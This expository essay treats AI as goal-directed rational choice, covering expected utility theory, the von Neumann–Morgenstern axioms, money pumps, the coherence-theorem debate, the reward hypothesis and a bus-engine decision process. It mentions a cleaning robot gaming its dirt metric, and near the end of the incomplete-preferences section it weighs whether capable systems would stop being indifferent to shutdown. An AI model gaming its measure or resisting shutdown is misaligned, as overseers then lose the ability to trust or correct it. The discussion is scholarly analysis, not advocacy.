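# Artificial intelligence defined as goal-directed decision-making, and what it shares with economics and decision theory

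## The definition and its roots in economics

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds and studies machines capable of intelligent behaviour. Researchers have never agreed on what "intelligent" means. One leading definition is that a system is intelligent if it chooses its actions well for reaching given goals. Economists have long described the rational consumer or firm in nearly the same terms, and the two fields share a vocabulary (preference, utility, probability) and much of their mathematics. They also share the problem that neither people nor machines can usually make perfect choices.

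### Three wordings

John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who proposed the name "artificial intelligence", first described the field's task by comparison with humans and later defined intelligence in terms of goals. In 1955 he took the lead in writing the proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The proposal, in a passage reprinted in the National Academy of Sciences' *John McCarthy* (2024), set the task of making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012), he objects to the word "imitate" and ties intelligence to the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism does them. His plainest definition is in an explainer for lay readers, *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), which describes intelligence as "the computational part of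 the ability to achieve goals in the world".

The word "computational" presumably excludes strength, money and luck, which also help in reaching goals. McCarthy did not consider the definition complete, though. Asked in the same text whether there is a solid definition of intelligence that doesn't refer to human intelligence, he answered "Not yet", because nobody could say in general which kinds of computation should be called intelligent.

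*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter in the first edition of Russell and Norvig's widely used textbook (1995), defines an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through effectors. This includes people, robots and, as a degenerate case, clocks. *What Is AI?*, the opening chapter of the fourth edition, defines a rational agent as one that acts to achieve the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome. What counts as rational at a given moment depends on the measure of success, everything the agent has perceived so far, what it knows about its environment, and the actions open to it.

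In this scheme an outside observer sets the measure of success. Russell and Norvig do not trust agents to judge themselves, because people who fail to get something often decide they never wanted it. The agent also does not need to contain the measure. A calculator can compute square roots without a stored description of what counts as doing it well. A poorly chosen measure leads to unwanted behavior. If the owner of a cleaning robot scores it by the amount of dirt it picks up, a clever robot will keep bringing in dirt to clean up.

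Parkes and Wellman (2015) make the link to economics explicit in *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*. They write that AI researchers aim to build "a synthetic homo economicus", a machine version of the perfectly rational chooser in neoclassical economics, which models consumers as maximising utility and firms as maximising profit. They call such a machine *machina economicus*.

These definitions set different standards. McCarthy's allows for kinds and degrees of intelligence, so even a mediocre chess program is slightly intelligent. Russell and Norvig's rational agent must make the best choice its information allows, and Parkes and Wellman describe an ideal they call mythical. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) survey other authors' versions in *(Ir)rationality in AI* and conclude that the field has no unified definition of a rational agent. Under all these definitions, how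 intelligent or rational a system is depends on how well its actions serve its goals, regardless of whether those goals are worthwhile.

### The rival definitions

Textbooks also defined artificial intelligence in other ways. *Introduction*, the first chapter of Russell and Norvig's third edition, collects eight definitions by different authors and sorts them by whether they concern thought or behaviour, and by whether their standard is human performance or an ideal called rationality.

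In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of whether a machine can act like a human. An interrogator asks written questions, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot tell from the answers whether a person or a computer wrote them. Russell and Norvig respond with a comparison to aviation. Engineers achieved flight once they stopped copying birds and studied aerodynamics, and nobody requires an aircraft to pass for a bird. McCarthy adds that a machine that passes the test should count as intelligent, but a machine could be intelligent and still know too little about people to imitate one.

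To say that a machine thinks like a human, a researcher needs evidence about human thinking. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon compared the reasoning steps of an early program, the General Problem Solver, with those of people working on the same problems. This work is as much psychology as engineering, and it is easy to confuse claims about how well a program performs with claims about how people think. According to Russell and Norvig, early authors would argue that an algorithm was a good model of the human mind because it did a task well.

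The remaining alternative definition, thinking rationally, means reasoning by the rules of logic. By 1965, programs existed that could in principle solve any solvable problem written in logical notation. In practice, a few hundred facts could exhaust a computer's resources if it had no guidance on which step to try next, which logic doesn't provide. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, sums up the purely logical reasoner's only rule as "If it's sound, do it!", and a reasoner that followed it would endlessly draw valid but worthless conclusions.

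Russell and Norvig give two reasons for preferring rational action. It is more general, because correct inference is only one way to act well. Pulling your hand off a hot stove by reflex, for example, works better than first deducing that you should. It also suits scientific work, because the standard is mathematically precise and researchers can sometimes derive from it a design that provably meets it. The first reason seems sound. The second is about what makes a good research programme, and a standard can be convenient to prove theorems about without capturing everything people mean by intelligence. David Poole and Alan Mackworth, in their textbook's *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, deny that there is anything further to capture. They judge an agent only by how it acts, and hold that an agent that acts intelligently is intelligent.

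### One choice, with numbers

A traveller has 75 minutes to get to an airport. The train always takes 60 minutes. A taxi takes 40 minutes on a clear road and 100 in a traffic jam, and the road is clear on four days out of five.

The traveller's goal of catching the plane does little to decide between the two choices, because either might achieve it. Doyle points out that goals of this kind specify what someone wants but not the relative merits of the alternatives. Following such a goal strictly can also lead to absurd behaviour. In an example from *What Is AI?*, a self-driving car with safety as its only goal would never leave the garage.

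Preferences carry more information. Suppose the traveller would most like to arrive with 35 minutes to spare (the taxi on a clear road), would find 15 minutes to spare nearly as good (the train), and would hate to miss the plane. A utility function turns this ranking into numbers, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes: say 100, 90 and 0. Probabilities express how likely each outcome is. The expected utility of an action is then the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

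EU(action) = Σ P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

For the taxi this gives 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, and for the train 1 × 90 = 90, so a rational traveller takes the train.

The taxi is faster on average, at 52 minutes against 60, but an average saving of eight minutes cannot make up for a one-in-five chance of missing the plane. Doyle points out more generally that options must be compared by their average utility, and that comparing them by average cost or time can lead to a different choice.

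The numbers are partly arbitrary. If the traveller doubles every utility and adds ten, the train still wins, 190 to 170. But the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter because the outcomes are uncertain. Lowering the train's 90 to 70 leaves the order of the three outcomes unchanged, yet the taxi then wins, 80 to 70. If the outcomes were certain, the traveller could choose using their ranking alone.

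Gathering information is also an action. If the traveller can first check a perfect traffic report, the best plan is to take the taxi on clear days and the train otherwise, which has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 = 98. The report adds 8 units of expected utility, so a rational agent would consult it if doing so reduced utility by less than that. Russell and Norvig use the same reasoning to answer an objection to their definition. A pedestrian who crosses a busy road without looking has perceived no truck, but crossing is still irrational because looking first was a better available action.

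A rational choice can turn out badly, because rationality depends on expected success given what the agent could perceive. If the traveller has no report and takes the train, the choice is rational even if the road turns out to have been clear. Russell and Norvig give the example of someone who rationally crosses an empty street to greet a friend but is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. A rational choice also does not require explicit calculation. A traveller who takes the train out of habit makes the same rational choice, and Doyle expected AI designers to prefer such built-in good choices because explicit calculation takes longer.

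### Describing, advising and building

Economists, decision theorists and AI researchers use the same formula for different purposes. Someone who keeps buying state lottery tickets to make money, for example, will lose money in the long run. An economist who wants to *describe* this person looks for preferences that would explain the purchases, perhaps the enjoyment of hoping to win. If no plausible preferences fit, the economist has a bad model. A decision theorist who wants to *advise* the person takes the aim of making money as given and concludes that buying tickets is a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes normative decision theory as concerned with how an agent's attitudes should fit together, not with which desires are appropriate. An AI researcher uses the formula to *build* a program. If an investment program started buying lottery tickets,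 its makers would treat that as a bug.

When behavior departs from the formula, the theory may be wrong, the choice may be wrong, or the product may be faulty. The distinction matters because the best-known evidence against rational choice is about people. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, reviews experiments in which human subjects violate expected utility theory. These experiments count against the theory as a description of people, but they do not show that a machine could not follow it. Naudé, an economist, suggests that AI systems may resemble homo economicus more closely than humans do.

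Builders may also be able to design an artificial agent's preferences, whereas economists have to work out the preferences people already have. Doyle pointed out in 1992 that the agent may still not have the preferences its designer wanted, because the designer made an error, the implementation distorted what the preferences meant, or the agent changed them in response to experience. Users and bystanders also have interests, which the agent's utility function need not include.

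Tarek Besold and Sara Uckelman argue in *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) that maximising utility is too thin a notion to count as rationality, which in ordinary use has to do with reasons and being able to give them. They add that utilitarian ethics also judges conduct by utility, so calling a utility-maximiser rational erases the difference between acting rationally and acting well. I think most economists would call the point about ethics weak, because utility in the modern sense only records what an agent prefers, whether those preferences are good or bad. The point about reasons is stronger, because the definition counts both the traveller's habit and the calculator's square-root key as successes, though neither involves any reasons that the agent could give.

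### How the fields came to share a theory

Expected utility theory began with a gambling puzzle. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 2ⁿ dollars if that takes *n* tosses. The chance of a game lasting *n* tosses is (1/2)ⁿ, so each possible length adds one dollar to the average prize, and the average is infinite. Yet nobody would pay much to play. According to Naudé, Daniel Bernoulli answered in 1738 that a sensible player maximises expected utility rather than expected money.

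The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the idea its modern form in 1944. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions will behave as if maximising expected utility. Their probabilities were objective, like the odds of a fair coin. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to subjective probabilities, meaning an agent's own degrees of belief. This extension matters for machines because a robot in an unfamiliar building has no known odds to work from. Von Neumann was also a pioneer of the electronic computer, and Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, call him "a common progenitor" of AI and decision theory.

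Herbert Simon worked in both artificial intelligence and economics. He built the General Problem Solver with Allen Newell, and he won the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics for showing that people settle for choices that are good enough. That idea grew into the study of bounded rationality.

Despite having founders like these, AI research developed separately from economics for many years, according to Russell and Norvig's *Introduction*, partly because making rational decisions looked too complicated to compute. Doyle attributes the separation more to the prestige of logic. He quotes Newell's 1982 principle that an agent will select an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. This principle does not involve weighing goals against each other or considering probabilities. Newell knew that a fuller account would lead to the economists' theory, but most AI programs of the time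 ignored such comparisons.

Better tools for handling probability helped to close the gap. Belief networks and influence diagrams chart which uncertain facts and decisions depend on which others, so a program does not need to store a separate probability for every combination of facts. *Decision Analytic Networks in Artificial Intelligence*, published in 1995, presents them as common ground that AI researchers and decision analysts had only recently discovered. Interest in decision-theoretic agents also revived in the 1990s. In the fourth edition of their textbook, Russell and Norvig call the pursuit of a given objective the "standard model" of AI and find it in neighbouring fields as well: a controller minimises a cost, a statistician's decision rule minimises a loss, and an economist's consumer maximises utility.

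Parkes and Wellman suggest that if machines respect the assumptions of rationality better than people do, economists' theories about how to design markets and other rules of interaction may suit machines better than they ever suited people. Parkes gives an example in *The unintended consequences of rationality*, a Harvard SEAS interview about the paper. Economists had shown that market designers can restrict themselves to rules under which each participant does best by revealing what it really wants. People seldom trade under such rules, but search engines sell advertising to automated bidders through systems of roughly this kind. Parkes also cites a program that achieved perfect rationality by essentially solving a two-player form of poker, though the game is restricted and solving it took decades of research. He expects that perfect rationality will almost surely stay out of reach in many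 complex settings.

The thesis therefore depends on an assumption, which Parkes and Wellman state openly, that AI succeeds in building a rational machine or comes close enough for it to be useful to think of AIs as rational. How close a machine must come, and whether a given machine does, are empirical questions.

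## When a goal can be written as a utility function

The airport traveller's utilities of 100, 90 and 0 were assumed. Anyone calculating expected utility for a real person or machine needs to know whether such numbers exist and where they come from. Von Neumann and Morgenstern settled both questions for any agent whose choices meet four conditions. AI researchers have argued since at least 2007 about whether a capable machine would have to meet those conditions.

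### The four conditions

Let X, Y and Z be lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability for each. (A certain outcome is a lottery with only one prize.) X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, X ≻ Y that it strictly prefers X, and X ~ Y that it is indifferent. The mixture pX + (1−p)Z gives X with probability p and Z the rest of the time. In modern form, the conditions are:

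- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity: its comparisons line up. If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: adding the same alternative to both sides, at the same odds, leaves a preference as it was. If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z for every Z and every p between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: nothing is infinitely good or bad. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some p below 1 makes pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y, and some q above 0 makes Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z.

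The theorem is that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u for which X ≽ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y.

The continuity condition sounds wrong to many people at first. Someone who would refuse any risk of death, however small, in return for a dollar violates it. But people who say they would refuse still accept such a risk when they cross a busy street to save a dollar on lunch.

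To find an agent's utilities, start with the best outcome, A, and the worst, C, and set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Then offer a choice between some middling outcome B for certain and a gamble with probability p of A and 1−p of C. At p = 1 the agent takes the gamble, and at p = 0 it takes B. Independence guarantees that a higher chance of A is always better, so the agent switches only once as p rises. Continuity guarantees a point of exact indifference where it switches. If that point is p = 0.7, then B is as good as a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, and

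u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

The traveller's 90 therefore means that taking the train is as good as a 90% chance of arriving with 35 minutes to spare and a 10% chance of missing the plane. The taxi has the same two possible outcomes, but only an 80% chance of arriving with 35 minutes to spare, so the traveller should refuse it.

More complicated lotteries reduce to the same form. Take a coin toss between B and C. By independence, the agent can replace B with its equivalent gamble, which leaves a 35% chance of A and a 65% chance of C. An agent that can do this for every lottery only has to compare the overall chance of A, which is the expected utility. This makes the theorem useful, because ten numbers are enough to determine every choice among ten outcomes, which form 45 pairs and infinitely many gambles.

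The values 1 and 0 for the two ends were arbitrary, which is why doubling the traveller's utilities and adding ten didn't change the decision. In general, if u describes an agent's preferences, so does a×u + b for any positive a and any b, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. B stays seven-tenths of the way from C to A under any such change. Squaring the numbers would keep the order but move B to 0.49, which implies different choices between gambles.

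It follows that "twice as much utility" has no meaning, and that the theorem provides no way to compare one person's utility with another's. An agent also does not accumulate utility like money. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) that asking how much utility someone had scored by the end of their life makes no sense, because adding a million to the total would change nothing.

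### Paying to go in circles

The usual argument for meeting the conditions is that an agent that violates them can lose something and get nothing in return. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has done much to popularise this argument, illustrates it with pizza. Suppose a customer prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No utilities fit these preferences, because they would require u(onion) > u(pineapple) > u(mushroom) > u(onion).

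The customer is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza.

1. The seller offers pineapple instead for one cent. The customer prefers pineapple and pays.
2. The seller offers to exchange the pineapple for onion, free of charge. The customer accepts.
3. The seller offers to exchange the onion for mushroom, also free. The customer accepts.

The customer now has the original slice and one cent less, and the seller can start again, a situation called a money pump. The customer has followed a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some way the customer cares about and no better in any other. Refusing every offer would have left the customer with the same slice and the cent.

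A customer with any of the six strict rankings of the three toppings is safe from this pump, so the argument is no reason to prefer one topping to another. It assumes that the customer's preferences are strong enough to pay a cent for each trade, and that the customer judges each offer without considering later ones. A customer who knew the whole sequence in advance could decline the first trade, so philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps for agents with foresight.

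Yudkowsky extends the idea to trade-offs. A hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If the administrator buys the transplant when ten such machines are still available, spending the same money on the machines would save 29 more lives. An administrator whose spending can't be improved in this way will act as if lives had a consistent price in dollars, perhaps without ever thinking of a figure. The match is only approximate, because some options are too large for the remaining budget.

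Independence is harder to defend in this way. Yudkowsky uses a version of a puzzle devised by the French economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million (1A) to a 90% chance of $5 million (1B). Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million (2B) to a 50% chance of $1 million (2A). If the utility u is 0 for nothing and 1 for $5 million, the first preference requires u($1 million) to be above 0.9. The second requires half of u($1 million) to be below 0.45, so u($1 million) must be below 0.9, and no utility function can satisfy both requirements.

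The second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin toss, which makes the money pump possible. A switch is set to A, and someone will toss a coin. On heads the player gets nothing, and on tails the player gets 1A or 1B, depending on the switch. Before the toss, the player faces 2A and 2B, prefers 2B, and pays a cent to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the player then faces 1A and 1B, prefers 1A, and pays another cent to move the switch back to A.

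But the player can escape by paying the first cent and then leaving the switch alone. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice, which means picking the best overall plan at the start and carrying it out. Peter Hammond, an economist, had shown in 1988 that independence follows if an agent both sticks to its plans and, at every stage, considers only what can still happen. A resolute player gives up the second requirement, and so must turn down a trade that looks attractive once the coin has landed. The player doesn't lose money for nothing, but whether turning down the trade is irrational is disputed.

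### Does capability imply a utility function?

Money pumps matter to AI researchers because they support an argument about how advanced machines will behave. According to this argument, an agent that doesn't act as an expected-utility maximiser will sometimes follow a dominated strategy. A sufficiently advanced machine won't follow any dominated strategy that humans could spot, so to humans it will look like an expected-utility maximiser. Yudkowsky treats this conclusion as the best interim guess about a machine that nobody can catch following a dominated strategy. Other writers also infer that such a machine would pursue its goals in a stubborn and possibly dangerous way, which involves a further argument about which goals favour gaining resources.

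Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), accepts that an advanced machine would look like a utility maximiser and denies that anything worrying follows. Take any policy at all, and let h be the complete history of what has happened so far. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Every policy maximises some utility function, because we can choose one under which that policy scores 1 at every step and any other policy scores less. Shah's example is a robot that does nothing but twitch. Over 100 steps, it scores 100 on a utility function that rewards twitching, and no other policy can score higher. No one can use the robot as a money pump, but it has no goal in the ordinary sense.

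The same device makes the pizza customer's choices consistent. If the outcome is the whole evening rather than the final slice, the customer may like evenings with three exchanges enough to pay a cent for one. A money pump works only if "mushroom pizza" at the start and "mushroom pizza" at the end count as the same outcome. Shah notes that the theorem has more content when outcomes are snapshots of the world at one moment. But snapshots leave out things people value, such as whether someone kept a promise, and there is no reason to assume a machine's preferences would concern snapshots alone.

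Katja Grace (2021), an AI researcher, replies that coherence arguments can still give reason to think goal-directed behaviour is more likely, even if they rule nothing out. An agent that notices it is losing things it values has a reason to change, and it is likely to change by pursuing those things more consistently. Shah's construction does not refute this, because it is a claim about tendencies. The claim does assume that the agent already values something, which is not true of the twitching robot.

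Training may give a system values that concern results. Developers who train a system by reinforcement learning, in which it learns from a numerical reward, usually score it on results, such as whether the code runs or the robot reaches the door. A policy that wastes resources going in circles gets a lower score, and training makes it less common. Such training would soon remove a liking for circular trades for their own sake. This is a good argument for expecting trained systems to be goal-directed, and Shah agrees that people may well build such systems. But the argument depends on how people train machines, and someone could train a machine differently. Coherence then describes how an agent that cares about results would trade them off.

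Utility functions also differ in how much they explain. The twitching robot's function is as long as a complete list of its actions, so nobody could use it to predict an action not already on the list. A function such as "get the parcel there as early as possible" is short and predicts a great deal, including what a delivery robot will do when a road closes. Shah expects a machine with an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because people can only write down fairly simple functions.

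Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), attacks the argument one step earlier. He defines a coherence theorem as one proving that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless its choices fit expected-utility maximisation. He then goes through the theorems that people usually cite and finds that none of them proves this:

| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
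|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that meet certain axioms fit a utility function | No link to dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Degrees of belief that break the rules of probability allow a set of bets with a sure loss | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain axioms behave like probabilities | The same |
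| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some suitable probabilities | It assumes completeness and transitivity from the start |

Dutch book arguments show that someone with inconsistent probabilities can accept trades that are certain to lose. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a person gives heads a probability of 60% and tails 70%. They would trade an apple for a promise of 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails, because they value the promise at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, even though they will receive only 0.8 apples either way. But someone with consistent probabilities can still have preferences that no utility function fits.

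Thornley's title annoyed some readers. One commenter on the post objected that the theorems are real and plainly concern coherence, and that hardly anyone had claimed they prove what an advanced AI must be like. The commenter added that a machine could violate an axiom in a single situation that never arises and be just as powerful. Thornley answered that he was denying a weaker claim, that every agent that is not a utility maximiser will follow a dominated strategy in at least one situation. He seems to be right that the theorems don't prove this. Yudkowsky describes his demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and refers readers to the complete class theorem for the real proof. The remaining support for the claim comes from money-pump arguments, which are weakest against an agent that violates completeness.

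### Preferences with gaps

The economist and game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) that completeness is perhaps the most doubtful of the axioms, even as a standard for rational people. Some options are so different that a person has no ranking of them. This is different from indifference, even if the person has to pick one anyway, and Thornley explains how to tell the two apart. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either one if a dollar is added to it. But if someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg probably won't create one. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, meaning that neither X ≽ Y nor Y ≽ X.

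A utility function cannot represent this gap in the person's preferences. If the egg and the album had equal utility, the egg plus a dollar would have more utility than the album, so the person would have to prefer it. Aumann showed that a weaker sort of utility function can still exist. It assigns X a higher number than Y whenever the agent prefers X to Y, but a higher number doesn't imply a preference.

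A pump for such a person would work like this. They have the egg, and someone offers them the album in exchange. They have no preference, so they may accept. Then someone offers them the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. They have no preference here either, so they may accept again, which leaves them with the egg and one dollar less, strictly worse than what they started with.

But the person's preferences don't compel the trade at either step. Thornley proposes a rule that blocks it: never choose an option that is strictly worse than one you have already turned down. A person who has turned down the egg therefore keeps the album. Thornley proves that an agent can always follow this rule without acting against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Following the rule protects such an agent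 from every pump of this kind.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book defends money pumps for all four axioms, holds that a rational choice may depend only on what can still happen. That principle, which a resolute chooser gives up in Allais's puzzle, forbids the rule. Thornley responds that the question for AI is what machines will do. A machine with a memory can follow the rule, and has a good reason to. Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so a machine with gaps in its preferences escapes those too. Thornley's critic fairly challenged him to describe a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences that doesn't look stupid, and Thornley said only that he was working on it.

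In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth pictures an agent of this kind as a committee that changes its pizza only by unanimous vote. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. The committee will trade plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for both together, but it won't trade one topping for the other. It never returns to a pizza it has traded away, yet no single utility function describes its preferences.

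Wentworth shows that a committee with enough members can represent any consistent preferences over a finite set of options. Each member has its own utility function, and the committee prefers an option only if no member objects. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok had proved a similar result for gambles with known odds in 2004. They showed that an agent whose preferences may be incomplete prefers one gamble to another when every utility function in some set agrees. Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Each trader can maximise utility while the market as a whole does not, because what the market will buy at given prices depends on which traders have become rich so far.

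The committee's habit of keeping what it has can leave it worse off. Thornley points out that if it holds A, and could trade A for B and then B for an improved A, it will refuse the first trade and miss the improvement.

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell credit Nate Soares, another AI researcher, with convincing Wentworth that a committee would do better to fill its gaps. They imagine themselves sharing a pizza, with these utilities:

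| | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if the offers come in the wrong order they can get stuck, because John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni. So before trading begins, they sign a contract under which John will sometimes allow the first move and David will sometimes allow the second. They choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. Suppose that over 100 evenings the contract turns ten mushroom pizzas into anchovy and ten anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. They get ten more pepperoni pizzas and ten fewer mushroom ones, and each gains ten units of utility.

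Repeated contracts of this sort would close every gap that matters, and the committee would become a single utility maximiser. Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and list its weak points. It requires the members to agree on which offers are likely, and to plan far ahead when signing the contract but, in the simple version, not at all when trading. Bargaining could also break down.

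The argument is also limited because it starts with a committee that refuses every trade it does not positively prefer. An agent that follows Thornley's rule does not behave like that, and may accept the anchovy and later the pepperoni without any contract. So the argument shows that one way of acting on incomplete preferences is wasteful, but not that every way is.

The dispute matters in practice because Thornley had suggested that designers could deliberately leave gaps in a machine's preferences, so that it has no preference about when people shut it down and no reason to use resources to prevent it. If capable systems tend to complete their preferences, they may not stay indifferent to shutdown timing in this way. The most reasonable conclusion for now is that a system can be competent with incomplete preferences, but that one able to rewrite its own commitments might have reasons to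 fill some of the gaps.

### From utility to reward

A utility function assigns a number to an outcome, which may be an entire history. Reinforcement learning uses a number at every step, the reward, and trains the system to obtain a high total:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and lower values make later rewards count for less. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising expected total reward.

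In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) went further and suggested that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities people associate with intelligence. A squirrel that maximises food, for example, has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, plan for winter and mislead other squirrels about its stores. Perception, memory, planning and social skill would then all develop because they help maximise one simple reward, and none would need a separate theory.

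This combines the claim that a number at each step can express any goal with the claim that pursuing that number produces the abilities. The second claim is about what learning can achieve, and it leaves open which rewards and environments would work and how much experience would be needed. The first is mathematical, so researchers have been able to test it by proof.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues (2022) objected in *Scalar reward is not enough* that agents often have several objectives, and that a single number represents them poorly. Suppose a designer combines safety and speed into a weighted average. One policy scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. Someone who wants a balance will choose the third, but no weighted average ranks it first, because one of the extreme policies always averages at least 5 and the balanced one averages 4.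 A single number can still work if the person's preferences meet the four axioms, because some utility function then ranks the balanced result highest. But it may not be possible to build that utility by adding up small rewards along the way.

Abel, Dabney, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. They found such tasks for each of three ways to specify a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, and as a ranking of the paths an agent might take.

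A small example shows why. A robot alternates between two rooms and presses a left or right button in each. Its task is to press the same side in both rooms, and either side will do. Its presses don't affect where it goes, so the value of a policy is the sum of a contribution from its button in room one and a contribution from its button in room two. The values of left–left and right–right therefore add up to the same total as the values of left–right and right–left, because each total contains all four possible contributions once. But if both matching policies were best and both mismatched ones worse, the first total would have to be larger, so no reward of this kind can express the task.

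Giving the robot a memory solves this problem. If the state includes the last button pressed, a reward of 1 for pressing the same side again expresses the task. Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient procedure that constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It applies to finite environments and to tasks given as a set or ranking of policies.

Bowling, Martin, Abel and colleagues (2023) then asked, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, exactly which goals a reward can express. They treat a goal as a preference over histories. If it meets the four axioms, it has a utility function u, and they found that one more condition makes u a sum of rewards. Let t be a single step, and let A and B be two ways in which things might continue. The agent must be indifferent between these two gambles:

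- t followed by A, with probability 1/(1+γ), or otherwise B alone
- t followed by B, with probability 1/(1+γ), or otherwise A alone

When γ is 1, both are fair coin tosses, and the condition is that the agent doesn't mind which of the two continuations has the extra step in front of it. The rest is short algebra. Equal expected utilities mean that

u(t, A) + γu(B) = u(t, B) + γu(A),

and therefore u(t, A) − γu(A) = u(t, B) − γu(B). The difference is the same whatever comes after t, so it belongs to the step itself. Call it r(t). Then u(t, A) = r(t) + γu(A), and applying this step after step gives the discounted total. The argument also works in reverse, so the reward hypothesis holds for goals that satisfy all five conditions and for no others. The discount may be constant, or it may vary from step to step.

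Many ordinary goals fail the fifth condition as they stand. Someone who likes variety prefers soup tomorrow after pizza tonight, and pizza tomorrow after soup tonight. The condition allows tonight's meal to change how much tomorrow's choice matters, but not to reverse the preference. A designer can solve this as for the robot, by recording last night's dinner as part of the state, so that pizza after pizza counts as a different event from pizza after soup. The designer has to judge how much to record. If the state includes the whole history, Shah's construction provides a reward for any behaviour, but the designer would have to know the right action in every situation before writing that reward down.

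## One decision problem solved by economists and by machine learning

A designer who has written a goal as a sum of rewards still has to find the actions that earn the highest total. This is hard when an action now changes what will be possible later. Economists and machine-learning researchers use the same equation for such problems, and both often illustrate it with the city buses of Madison, Wisconsin.

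Harold Zurcher was in charge of maintaining those buses. Each month he had to decide, for every bus, whether to keep its engine or replace it with one rebuilt in the company's workshop. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, the economist John Rust (1987) analysed about ten years of Zurcher's records, covering 162 buses. On the newer buses, a replacement cost roughly $8,000. Keeping an old engine delayed that expense, but old engines cost more to run and were more likely to fail on the road, which meant towing, repairs and annoyed passengers. The engines Zurcher replaced had run about 216,000 miles on average.

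### The problem as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process has five parts:

- States: the situations the decision-maker can be in. For a bus, the state is the mileage since the last replacement, which Rust divided into 90 bands of 5,000 miles.
- Actions: keep or replace.
- Rewards: a number for each action in each state, here minus the month's cost.
- Transition probabilities: the odds of each next state, given the present state and action. In a month a kept engine moves up by zero, one or two bands. A replaced engine starts again from zero.
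- The discount factor γ, which makes later costs count for less.

Minimising costs comes to the same thing as maximising rewards, and is easier to follow here. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, is then

V(x) = min { c(x) + γ Σ P(y | x) V(y),  R + c(0) + γ Σ P(y | 0) V(y) }

V(x) is the lowest expected discounted long-run cost for a bus at mileage x. The first option, keeping the engine, costs c(x) to run the bus this month, plus the discounted long-run cost from next month on. That future cost is averaged over every mileage y the bus might have reached, using the probability P(y | x) of reaching y from x. The second option is to pay R for a replacement, run the bus this month at the cost of a new engine, c(0), and continue from there. The manager takes the cheaper option.

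V appears on both sides of the equation because the best plan must continue with the best plan for whatever state the bus is in next. A year of monthly choices for one bus allows 4,096 different sequences, but a manager who knew V could compare two numbers each month instead.

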